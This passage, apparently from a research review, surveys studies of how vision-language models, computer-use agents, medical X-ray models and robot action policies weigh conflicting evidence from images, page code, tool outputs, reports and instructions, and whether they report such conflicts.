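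Zhang and colleagues say that the instruction works for beliefs but fails for actions, but their evidence for each claim comes from different models. The instruction corrected most of GPT-5.4's beliefs, while the four models that ignored it when clicking were open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. It is unknown whether GPT-5.4 would click correctly with the same instruction.

### When the page code deserves trust

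The study always counts the visible pixels as correct, which is right by definition for questions about what the screen shows. But an agent usually needs to know the program's state, and the page code may be a good guide to that.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on a standard set of desktop tasks and removed one channel at a time. The agent scored 65.6% with everything, 62.8% without the accessibility tree and 66.1% without screenshots and mouse control. It kept its code and command-line tools in each case. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well without seeing the screen.

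Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case with 180 probes in which the structure was true but the relevant part of the screenshot was too blurred to read. Given only the blurred screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 54% of the time, close to guessing. With the true structure added, it was right 95% of the time. When the structure was false, the model repeated it 84% of the time with a blurred screenshot and 45% with a clear one. InternVL3-8B repeated it 92% and 72% of the time. Both models relied less on the structure when they could read the screen, as they should, but InternVL3-8B adjusted much less.

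How far agents should adjust depends on how reliable each view is, as with photo descriptions that are usually true. If the page code is right for 98% of labels and an agent misreads 10% of small text, then when only one of them is right, it will be the page code about 84% of the time. Trusting the page code is therefore a sensible policy for small, blurred or partly covered text, where the agent cannot tell whether it has misread.

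The same defence is weak for the "Reservations" button. The average error rate for small text is a poor guide to errors on a clearly legible word, and no one would mistake "Reservations" for "Budget Truck". An agent that can read the button well should treat the screenshot as strong evidence of the button's label.

Overall accuracy is the wrong basis for trusting page code that may be stale. Suppose a page has 200 fixed labels and one share price, and its code was captured a few seconds before the screenshot. The code may be wrong only about the price, which makes it 99.5% accurate, but an agent that reads the price from the code will get an outdated answer almost every time the price moves. How much the agent trusts the code should depend on whether the field changes and how old the capture is.

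Always trusting the screenshot would not solve this either. The screenshot was the newer capture in every stale probe. If the crawler had taken the screenshot first, the page code would have held the current price, and the study's scoring would have counted that price as an error. The neutral prompt gave no capture times, so the models had little basis for deciding which value was newer.

The software that runs an agent can supply this information or check the page again. Vardanyan's system gives each capture a version number and rejects clicks on elements from an old version, so an agent that chooses number 10 to press "Cancel" cannot press "Delete" because the numbering has changed. Wang and colleagues' interface looks up the target again immediately before each action and stops if the target has changed. Jiang and colleagues' system monitors the page while the agent plans, and cancels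 the action if anything relevant has moved or changed. This monitoring would catch the rise in the ticket price, which an agent comparing its screenshot with its page code would miss.

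## Tool outputs and medical reports that contradict the image

Computer-use agents automatically receive the page structure alongside the screenshot. Other agents call a tool, such as a text reader or an object detector, to get a second account of an image. The agent writes a short command, for example to look for a clock, and a separate program examines the image and adds its result to the text the agent has read so far. If that result is wrong about the image, it creates a cross-modal conflict.

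*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six tools of this kind to agents built on two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL. The text reader returns only text. The detector returns each object's coordinates and a copy of the image with boxes drawn on it, and the tools for outlining objects and estimating depth also return pictures. When the detector finds nothing, it has no boxes to draw, so the agent learns of the result mainly from words.

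### A detector that misses a visible object

To test how much such words can change a model's answer, Liu and colleagues used Visual Genome, a collection of photos with lists of the objects in them. They chose objects that were present and, where the detector's output would normally appear, inserted a message that the detector had either found the object with high confidence or found no such object. They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

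The average probability was 0.993 with the true message and 0.142 with the false one. Prompting the agent to distrust tool outputs that contradict what it sees raised the latter figure only to 0.461. Liu and colleagues do not report the probability without a message, so part of the 0.993 may come from the true message rather than the photo.

Whether 0.142 is too low depends on how often the detector misses visible objects. Suppose the photo alone puts the odds that the object is there at 99 to 1. A probability of 0.142 means odds of about 1 to 6, so the detector's message would have to count as evidence of about 600 to 1 that the object is absent. The message is that strong only if the detector misses fewer than one visible object in 600. If the photo alone gives odds of 9 to 1, a detector that misses one in 54 could justify the same final probability.

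The real tools in the study seem to have been much less reliable than that. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model judge a sample of ordinary tool calls. It considered 802 of the outputs checkable against the image and found at least 309 of them (39%) wrong. The sample mixes all the tools and the judge made some mistakes, but an agent shown this record should not let one "not found" result overrule an object that is clearly visible in the image.

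### Calls that correct an answer and calls that spoil one

In ordinary use, the agent chooses its own calls and the tools really run. The smaller Qwen3-VL model, with 30 billion parameters, made 15,782 tool calls on five sets of questions about images. Liu and colleagues made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after each call. In 11.8% of calls, a wrong answer became right, and in 9.9%, a right answer became wrong. The other 78.3% didn't change whether the answer was right, though some may have helped at a later step.

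The researchers tested whether false outputs caused the damage by examining the 309 calls in which the agent's answer had been right and the output was wrong. The answer then became wrong in 43 of them (13.9%). They call this a rough estimate because two runs of the judge disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether an output was checkable or correct.

The estimate should also be compared with the rate for all calls. Since 11.8% of all calls corrected a wrong answer, at most 88.2% can have started from a right one. Calls in general therefore turned at least 11.2% of right answers into wrong ones. Wrong outputs may be little more harmful than the average call, in which case some of the damage comes from other causes, such as the extra material the agent has to read.

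The remedy that gives *ToolGate* its name acts before the tool runs. In principle, the value of a call is:

value = P(final answer is right | agent makes the call) − P(final answer is right | agent skips it)

Nobody can observe the same run both with and without a tool call, so Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on a substitute measure. They counted a past call as worthwhile only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the agent went on to finish correctly. The classifier reads the question, the agent's reasoning so far, earlier tool outputs and the proposed call, but not the image. If its score is below 0.5, the system skips the call and tells the agent so in a fixed message, and the agent carries on.

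| Model | Classifier | Accuracy | Token cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | None | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Trained on other question sets | 71.2% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Trained on the same question sets | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | None | 75.2% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Trained on other question sets | 75.3% | 69% | 0.20 |

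The best-supported result is that token use fell by about a third. The larger model stayed as accurate with one tool call for every five questions, so the tools can't have added much to what the model got from the image alone.

The gain of 1.7 points in the third row is less certain. Four of the five question sets have as many training runs as test questions, or nearly as many, so the classifier was probably trained on the same questions it was scored on. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

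Prompting did not have the same effect. When the agent had to say whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. Telling the agent to use tools sparingly barely changed the cost.

A much simpler classifier that used only the type of tool as input reached 72.1% accuracy at 75% of the cost, so much of the benefit came from avoiding tools that had rarely helped this agent. But every version decides whether to use a tool before its output is available. The method therefore gives the agent fewer chances to be misled by false outputs, but doesn't make it better at rejecting them.

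### Two X-ray models that disagree

An agent that consults two tools sometimes has to choose between their answers. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, trained a chest X-ray agent to make this choice. The agent is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and sends each question and scan to two medical vision-language models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, which reply in text.

The agent is trained with reinforcement learning. It makes several attempts at the same question and is prompted to trust one of the tools at random when they disagree. Each attempt earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following each of two formatting rules, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The agent isn't told how accurate the tools are, so it has to learn from the rewards which tool tends to be right about which kind of question.

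| | Accuracy on 618 questions | Right choice when the tools disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model, no tools | 52.4% | – |
| MedGemma-4B alone | 66.7% | about 44% |
| Lingshu-7B alone | 70.2% | about 56% |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Trained agent with both tools | 73.8% | 63.8% |

The last column covers only disagreements in which one tool was right. Huai and colleagues do not give the single tools' figures for this column, but they can be calculated from the overall accuracies and the number of these disagreements, which is about 174 based on the published percentages. By these figures, the untrained agent was right slightly less often than if it had always trusted Lingshu. In one example, it accepted Lingshu's detailed but wrong explanation over MedGemma's brief, correct one, while the trained agent accepted MedGemma's.

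The trained agent made about 13 more correct choices than it would have by always trusting Lingshu. The result is encouraging, but the test was small. On the largest of the three question collections, where the two tools are about equally accurate, the agent chose correctly in 56.3% of disagreements, not far above chance. The agent was also trained and tested on different questions from the same collections, so what it learned about the tools may not hold for scans from another hospital.

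### Answers without a scan

A model that has not used the scan cannot check a false report against it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models used the scan by changing it while keeping the question the same. They asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, and included two language models that received no images among the eight.

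One of these text-only models, MedGemma-27B, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, more than two systems that received the scans, Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%). LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. On a subset of questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes".

Four systems clearly used the scan. When the researchers replaced it with one from a patient with the opposite finding, these systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers, compared with 18% to 26% when the new scan came from a patient with the same finding. They still kept about half of their correct answers when the new scan contradicted them.

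Models also reacted differently when they received no scan at all. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B answered anyway and repeated 64.3% of the answers it had got right with the scan. On the radiology questions in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, the average accuracy of commercial models fell only from 77.3% to 68.1% when the images were missing. So a high score on such an exam is weak evidence that a model can read scans.

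### Reports that contradict the scan

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, took 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, with text from each patient's record. To create direct conflicts, they then paired scans with text from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. The models had to say whether the patient's chest was abnormal.

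| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and matching text | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Scan only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Correct scan, text from an opposite patient | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Correct text, scan from an opposite patient | 82% | 82% | 80% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the text. The scan barely influenced any of the three models. If GPT-5 had ignored it completely, swapping the text would have cut its accuracy to 17%, one point below the actual result. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that six open models also relied heavily on text, with both eye scans and chest X-rays.

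Following the text can be a reasonable policy here, as it can with photo descriptions that are usually true. If GPT-5's errors from the text are independent of its errors from the scan, the text is right in about 71% of the cases where only one of them is right. But the results don't show that GPT-5 made an exception when the scan had an unmistakable abnormality, and instructing it to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

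But the commercial models did not rely on every text. When Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five misleading reports from other examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a much older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared several kinds of misleading material. A radiologist selected 240 chest X-rays, chose a plausible wrong finding for each, and rewrote three kinds of text to suggest it. Two other conditions used images. One presented another patient's scan as an earlier scan of the same patient, and the other added an arrow to the current scan that pointed to the wrong place. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose among twelve answers. The table gives averages over the ten models. For each model, it counts only the cases that model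 had answered correctly from the scan alone.

| Misleading material | Correct answers abandoned | New answers that matched the false suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the scan | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier scan from another patient | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

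False text usually led the models to the finding it named, while false images mostly led them to a wrong answer other than the one intended. This difference may be due as much to clarity as to modality, because the note names the finding, whereas an arrow only marks a spot. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise the intended finding in the misleading images. Some of the changes were due to instability, since even an arrow pointing to the right place made models abandon 42.4% of their correct answers.

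The models were also poor at reading these scans. Their accuracy from the scan alone ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing, to 35.8%, so some of their correct answers were luck. Deferring to a note is mostly sensible for models this inaccurate. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% from the scan alone, 70.8% with a true note and 10.8% with a false one. Notes would lower its overall accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of them were false.

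Lee and colleagues tried two instructions on GPT-5.5. Telling it that the scan was the primary evidence did little, consistent with Restrepo and colleagues' findings. Telling it to prefer the scan when the text disagreed reduced the share of correct answers lost to false notes from 76.7% to 41.1%. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with true notes, so the model may simply have paid less attention to all notes, true or false.

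### Trust that follows the record

A specialised tool can deserve an agent's trust when it reads images more accurately than the agent does. Lotfinia and colleagues tested several systems, including a classifier trained only to recognise findings on chest X-rays. Averaged over patients with and without the finding in question, the classifier was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B would gain by consulting the classifier, but not by following it against clear evidence. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%, so a radiologist's report would deserve considerably more weight than the classifier's output.

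To weigh sources correctly, an agent needs to know how reliable each one has been and act on that knowledge. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on reliability information, using web searches without images. They rewrote the search results to contain a plausible false answer, labelled them with a reliability score and told the models to consider the score. Six models adopted the false answer in 71.5% of cases when the score was 0.10, 71.8% when it was 0.50 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Using the words "low" and "high" instead of scores had a slightly larger effect, with the models adopting the false answer in 70.3% and 74.9% of cases.

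A label marking a source as nearly always wrong should have more effect than this. However, models could not have answered many of the questions without the search, so they had little to replace the false answer with. Several search results could also repeat the same falsehood, and agreement between unreliable sources is evidence if they are independent.

Calculations give a cleaner comparison, because the models can usually do them without a tool. Six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when a code-running tool returned it, and in 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool, but the gap suggests that these models trust a result partly because a tool produced it.

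Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems and found that when a model's reasoning contradicted the tool, the model followed its own reasoning over half of the time. Such conflicts occurred in 40% to 60% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Telling models to be more sceptical of tools would make this problem worse.

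Some recent models can use a track record well when they receive it in full. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios, again text-only, about working with an unreliable partner. Each scenario gives the partner's success rate, how that rate may change, and the penalty for every mistake and every check, so the best decision at each step can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision 99.0% of the time. Six other models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so between 80.9% and 93.2% of the time.

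The weaker models often bought checks that weren't worth the price, much as the Qwen agent called tools that did not change its answer. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, the check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

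## Robots whose camera view and instructions point to different actions

A medical report or a detector's output describes an image and can be false. The instruction "pick up the milk" is a command rather than evidence about the world, so a camera view cannot contradict it in the way that a photo contradicts a false caption. The robot should use the instruction to determine which object to fetch and the camera to locate it. If the milk is in plain view, the robot has no conflicting evidence to weigh and should go to it.

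A robot's camera view can conflict with its instructions when the scene suggests a different action from the one requested. Suppose a robot has practised at a table where it always fetched the ketchup, and a user now asks for the milk next to the ketchup. Seeing the table gives the robot no reason to doubt the request, but it may still trigger the practised movement.

### How a robot learns to move from words and pictures

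A vision-language-action model, also called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) describe two such models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Each combines a vision-language model with an action expert, a second network that produces the movements. In π0.5, the vision-language model has about three billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million.

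These models learn by imitating demonstrations, for example recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. Both use a method called flow matching. For each short demonstrated movement, the training program mixes the movement with random noise:

noisy movement = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated movement

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The action expert receives this mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and training reduces the squared error in its prediction of the demonstrated movement minus the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to turn it into a movement in small steps.

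The error depends only on how closely the movement matches the demonstration. Training therefore rewards a policy for using the words only where they improve the prediction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that they often don't, because people usually record the same task again and again in a fixed scene. Bayes' rule shows the consequence:

P(action | scene, words) = P(action | scene) × P(words | action, scene) ÷ P(words | scene)

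If one table always comes with "pick up the ketchup", the last two terms are both 1, and the scene alone predicts the action. If the same table came equally often with "pick up the milk", the two actions would be equally likely given the scene, and the policy would need the words to choose between them. When there is only one task, a policy that ignores the words fits the demonstrations as well as one that reads them, so training doesn't favor either. The rule therefore doesn't prove that a policy trained on a single task will ignore the words.

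### Policies trained without instructions

In January 2026, Lian and colleagues tested how much worse a robot policy performs if it never receives an instruction. They trained a policy on camera images alone and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

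They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks:

| LIBERO task set | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Each scene in the first three sets belongs to one task, but all ten tasks in the Goal set share a scene, so the picture does not show whether the bowl should go into the drawer or onto the stove. A policy that chose one of the ten tasks at random and performed it as well as the fully trained policy would succeed 9.7% of the time.

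These results show that the words were unnecessary in most of the benchmark, but they don't show that ordinary policies ignore them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *When Vision Overrides Language* by withholding the instruction from policies trained with it. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for the open model OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.5's predecessor, π0. So π0 depended heavily on having an instruction, although removing it may also disrupt a policy simply because the input is unfamiliar.

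Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 departed from the original demonstration when the instruction changed. Leaving the instruction empty or reversing its directions, such as "left" for "right", had a strong effect, while naming objects that were not in the scene had comparatively little. The measure shows that words influence the action, but not that they lead to the right one.

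### Another task in a familiar scene

To test whether the instruction determines what a robot does, Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO layouts and gave each a different task that was also possible there. They call these counterfactual instructions. Their benchmark, published in February 2026, has 50 such tasks. In some, the target is an object that had only been part of the background in training. In others, it is an object that the policies had not seen when they were fine-tuned on LIBERO.

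| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the familiar object | Completed the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

Every policy completed the task it had practised in that scene far more often than the one it was asked to do. A trial can count in both halves of the table if the robot touches both objects. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object. The share of trials in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average over three policies, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. This fits the idea that the robot tends to reach for the familiar object, though removing it also left fewer wrong objects to touch.

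Fang and colleagues describe the scene's usual action as a prior that the instruction has to overcome. In the warehouse gate example, a strong prior could rightly outweigh a weak message. Here, no prior should outweigh the instruction, however strong, because someone asked for the milk would almost never fetch the ketchup. A clear request is therefore overwhelming evidence about which action is wanted, even though it gives no information about the state of the table.

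Their remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided action = action without words + w × (action with words − action without words)

For π0.5, w is set to 1.5, which multiplies the change that the words make to the robot's movement by 1.5. If the hand would move 10 cm to the left without the words and 6 cm with them, the guided movement is 4 cm to the left. The better of two versions uses a separate policy, trained on images alone, to predict the movement without words. This version raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the familiar task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot still completed the familiar task more often than the requested one.

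Results varied more in trials with a real arm. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and, for most scenes, a single demonstration of each alternative, then gave each instruction ten times. With three identical cups in a row, the familiar task was to pick up the middle one. The robot went for the middle cup eight times when asked for the left one and seven times when asked for the right one. With soft drink cans of the same shape, the familiar task was to pick up the Coke, but the robot went for the Sprite all ten times it was asked to and the Fanta nine times. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, and it often added the banana when told to move only the apple.

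Guidance raised average success in these trials by 17.2 percentage points, but it helped little with the cups. With guidance, the robot chose the left cup three times instead of twice and the right cup four times instead of three.

### The name survives, but the arm goes elsewhere

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) changed only the name of the object in the pick-up instruction, always to that of another object the robot could see and reach. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, along with two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the camera view will change. The table shows which object each policy clearly tried to approach or pick up.

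| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | six real scenes | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | six real scenes | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In the real scenes, π0.5 successfully handled the familiar object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. The robots could grasp objects, but they mostly grasped the familiar one instead of the one requested.

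Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the arm rarely went to it. This rules out the new name being lost on its way through the model. But the probes read the states at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name, so they could recover "milk" even if the policy had not found the milk on the table.

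In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up again. This suggests that the policy may have failed to connect the new name with the right object, in which case the error came before any weighing of the request against the scene.

### When the words override the camera

So far, a familiar scene has overridden the robot's instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) that instructions can also override what the camera shows. They recorded where the gripper first closed in simulated LIBERO tasks with six policies.

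In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another one, but the instruction stayed the same. Five policies closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old place in 121 of 200 trials and found the moved object in 42.

The arm may be returning to the old place either because the scene looks familiar or because the policy has learned to connect the object's name with that place. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else during its own training demonstrations. A policy that follows the scene will go to the scene's usual target, one that follows the learned link between name and place will go to where the requested object stood in training, and one that looks for the object will go to where it is now.

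| Policy | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. The three π models responded to the changed wording but moved to a memorized location where a different object now stood.

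π0.5 behaves differently here than in the test by Jiang and colleagues, where it mostly went for the familiar object. The layout of the benchmark may explain part of this. In the LIBERO Object set, every target stands at one of two places during training. If the milk's old place is where the ketchup now stands, an arm sent there by the word "milk" will pick up the ketchup, and an observer will record a preference for the familiar object. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing cases in which the two places differ. Jiang and colleagues used every other object in each scene, so their count for π0.5 may mix the two shortcuts. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their π0.5 went for the familiar object in 86.5% of trials and the two places cannot have coincided in all of those.

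### Cutting two routes from words to movement

π0.5 differed from the other policies in another way. After an object moved, the attention from its name followed it to the new position, where it was 6.4 times the average for the image. For the four other policies measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. π0.5 therefore seemed to locate the object and still usually sent the arm to the old place.

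Attention alone can't show whether a policy uses what it has located, so Zhang and colleagues ran a masking test. In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. The positions that produce movement can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to the image positions, which have already attended to the instruction. The researchers blocked one route at a time and left the image and instruction unchanged.

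A stricter count of the results from the test with swapped objects excluded two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood where other targets had stood in training, so the arm might have ended up there by repeating a learned movement. Excluding them reduced π0.5's successes in finding the moved object from 42 to 29 of 200.

| Blocked route | Found the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
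| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 |

Blocking the route through the image removed every success, so π0.5 does use the object's location in the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the successes, which means that this route had been pulling the arm back to the object's old place. The effect is larger than it looks, because under the stricter count success was possible in only three of the five tasks. If each task had 40 trials, the policy found the moved object in 64 of 120, or 53%.

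This is better evidence of a weighting failure than most of the tests with photos and captions. The right answer is clear because the object is where the camera shows it, and the memory of its old place deserves no weight once it has moved. In this respect it resembles a conflict between an image and a model's memory. But the finding applies only to π0.5. π0's attention had not followed the moved object to begin with, and blocking either route produced no successes by the stricter count. π0.5 had the same trouble with the BBQ sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle.

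Zhang and colleagues turned the test into a correction that needs no further training. At each small step from noise to movement, they measure how much each route changes the prediction, then strengthen one effect and remove the other:

corrected prediction = original prediction + 5 × effect of the image route − effect of the direct route

On the Object set with swapped objects, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 on a small group of development tasks, using starting positions that also appear in the final evaluation, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

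Counterfactual Action Guidance, a remedy for policies that neglect their instructions, made performance worse in this test. With it, π0.5 found the moved alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and mostly closed its gripper on the butter that now stood in the soup's place. The method amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the pull towards the soup's old place, so it can make the instruction shortcut worse.

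### Success in a familiar scene

Both shortcuts rely on a pairing that held throughout training, either between a scene and one task or between an object's name and one place. The policy keeps acting on that pairing when the current instruction or image no longer fits it. The same π0.5 can ignore a new request in one test and a moved object in another, so it is misleading to say that robots depend more on vision than on language, or the reverse.

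When a benchmark reuses its training layouts, a policy makes the same movement whether it recognises the scene, remembers the object's place or looks for the object. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes, so that route hardly matters there, although it causes many errors once the object has been moved. High success in the original scenes therefore shows that a policy can carry out the movement, but not that it used the instruction to choose the object or the camera view to locate it.

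A benchmark that tests whether a policy uses its instructions may not test whether it uses its camera view. The tasks in the Goal set share one scene, so the set exposes policies that ignore their instructions. But the objects also stay in the same places, so a policy can pass by linking each instruction to a remembered location. π0.5 succeeds in about 98% of the Goal tasks when the objects are in their usual places. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by more than 30 cm, it reached 24% of them and completed 6% of the tasks.

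None of these studies tested π0.7, which Physical Intelligence described in April 2026, so the figures for π0.5 may not hold for it. The most direct remedy is to break the pairings during training, and a few examples may help a lot. Fang and colleagues compared policies trained with zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four of the rarer tasks for the real arm. Without guidance, the robot completed 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials, respectively.

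## Whether models report a conflict or hide it

An agent that has weighed its evidence correctly still has to decide how to act on it. In the warehouse gate example, the caretaker's message and the yard photo together give a 69% probability that the gate is open. Suppose a wasted trip takes an hour, while a call to the caretaker takes five minutes and settles the question. Sending the van at once would waste about 19 minutes on average, so the agent should call first. If the photo had also favoured "open" by 4 to 1, the odds would have been 36 to 1 and the expected waste under two minutes, so the agent could have skipped the call.

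With these times, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wasted trip is above 5/60, or about 8%. If a failed delivery wasted ten hours instead of one, the threshold would fall below 1%.

A strong conflict can also mean that something is wrong with a source. Suppose the message and the photo are each right 99% of the time. They will disagree in about 2% of cases, and their evidence will then cancel out, leaving the agent at 50%, as if it had seen neither. But if one photo in twenty is out of date and no better than a guess, more than half of all disagreements will involve an outdated photo. An agent that answers only "open" or "closed" hides the disagreement from a dispatcher who would want to know about it.

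Tests with two fixed answers, such as MC2, do not let a model report a conflict. A model that would have requested a new photo must choose one of the answers, and its choice then counts as a preference for images or text.

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tests whether models report a conflict when given the option. Each of its 1,289 test items pairs a photo with a caption in which one object or attribute is wrong. The model can choose the photo's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer or "Conflicting information – cannot answer". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the last option in 88.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 86.8%. GPT-4.1 Mini chose it in only 13.6% and mostly gave the photo's answer. Most of the open models almost never reported a conflict.

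However, the extra option reveals to the model that a conflict is possible. Every test item also contains a conflict, so a model that always chose this option would score 100%.

### Two texts, two pictures or one of each

In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) let models answer freely and counted how often they mentioned a conflict. They made three versions of each of 500 questions about photos. The first paired the photo with a description that GPT-4o wrote to contradict it. The second paired that false description with a true one and left out the photo. The third paired the photo with a picture that DALL-E 3 generated from the false description.

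The team tested GPT-4o and two families of open models, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer mentioned the conflict. They report that models recognised conflicts up to 90% of the time within one modality, but as little as 3% of the time when the evidence was split across modalities. These figures must come from different models or prompts, because the largest decline the team gives for text and images is 65%. Still, every model did far worse with a text and a picture than with two texts or two pictures.

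The models noticed conflicts between two pictures about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so weak vision alone does not explain the gap. But a generated picture may differ from the photo in many ways besides the disputed detail, which could make conflicts between pictures easier to notice. Telling the models to report any conflict, or asking them directly whether the sources gave the same answer, helped them detect more conflicts but did not close the gap.

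Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance in attention. The model gives each part of its input a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that texts get a raw score of 3 and pictures a score of 1. Two texts then get equal shares, as do two pictures. But a text paired with a picture gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as the picture, which gives the text 88% of the total. The model then relies mainly on the text instead of comparing the two.

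To test this explanation, the researchers raised the attention scores of the source that contributed less. When they also asked directly whether the sources agreed, this improved detection of conflicts between text and images by 18 percentage points. Attention therefore affects whether a model reports a conflict. The models also tended to rely on whichever source came first, and giving more attention to the second improved detection within a single modality too, so the effect isn't specific to modality.

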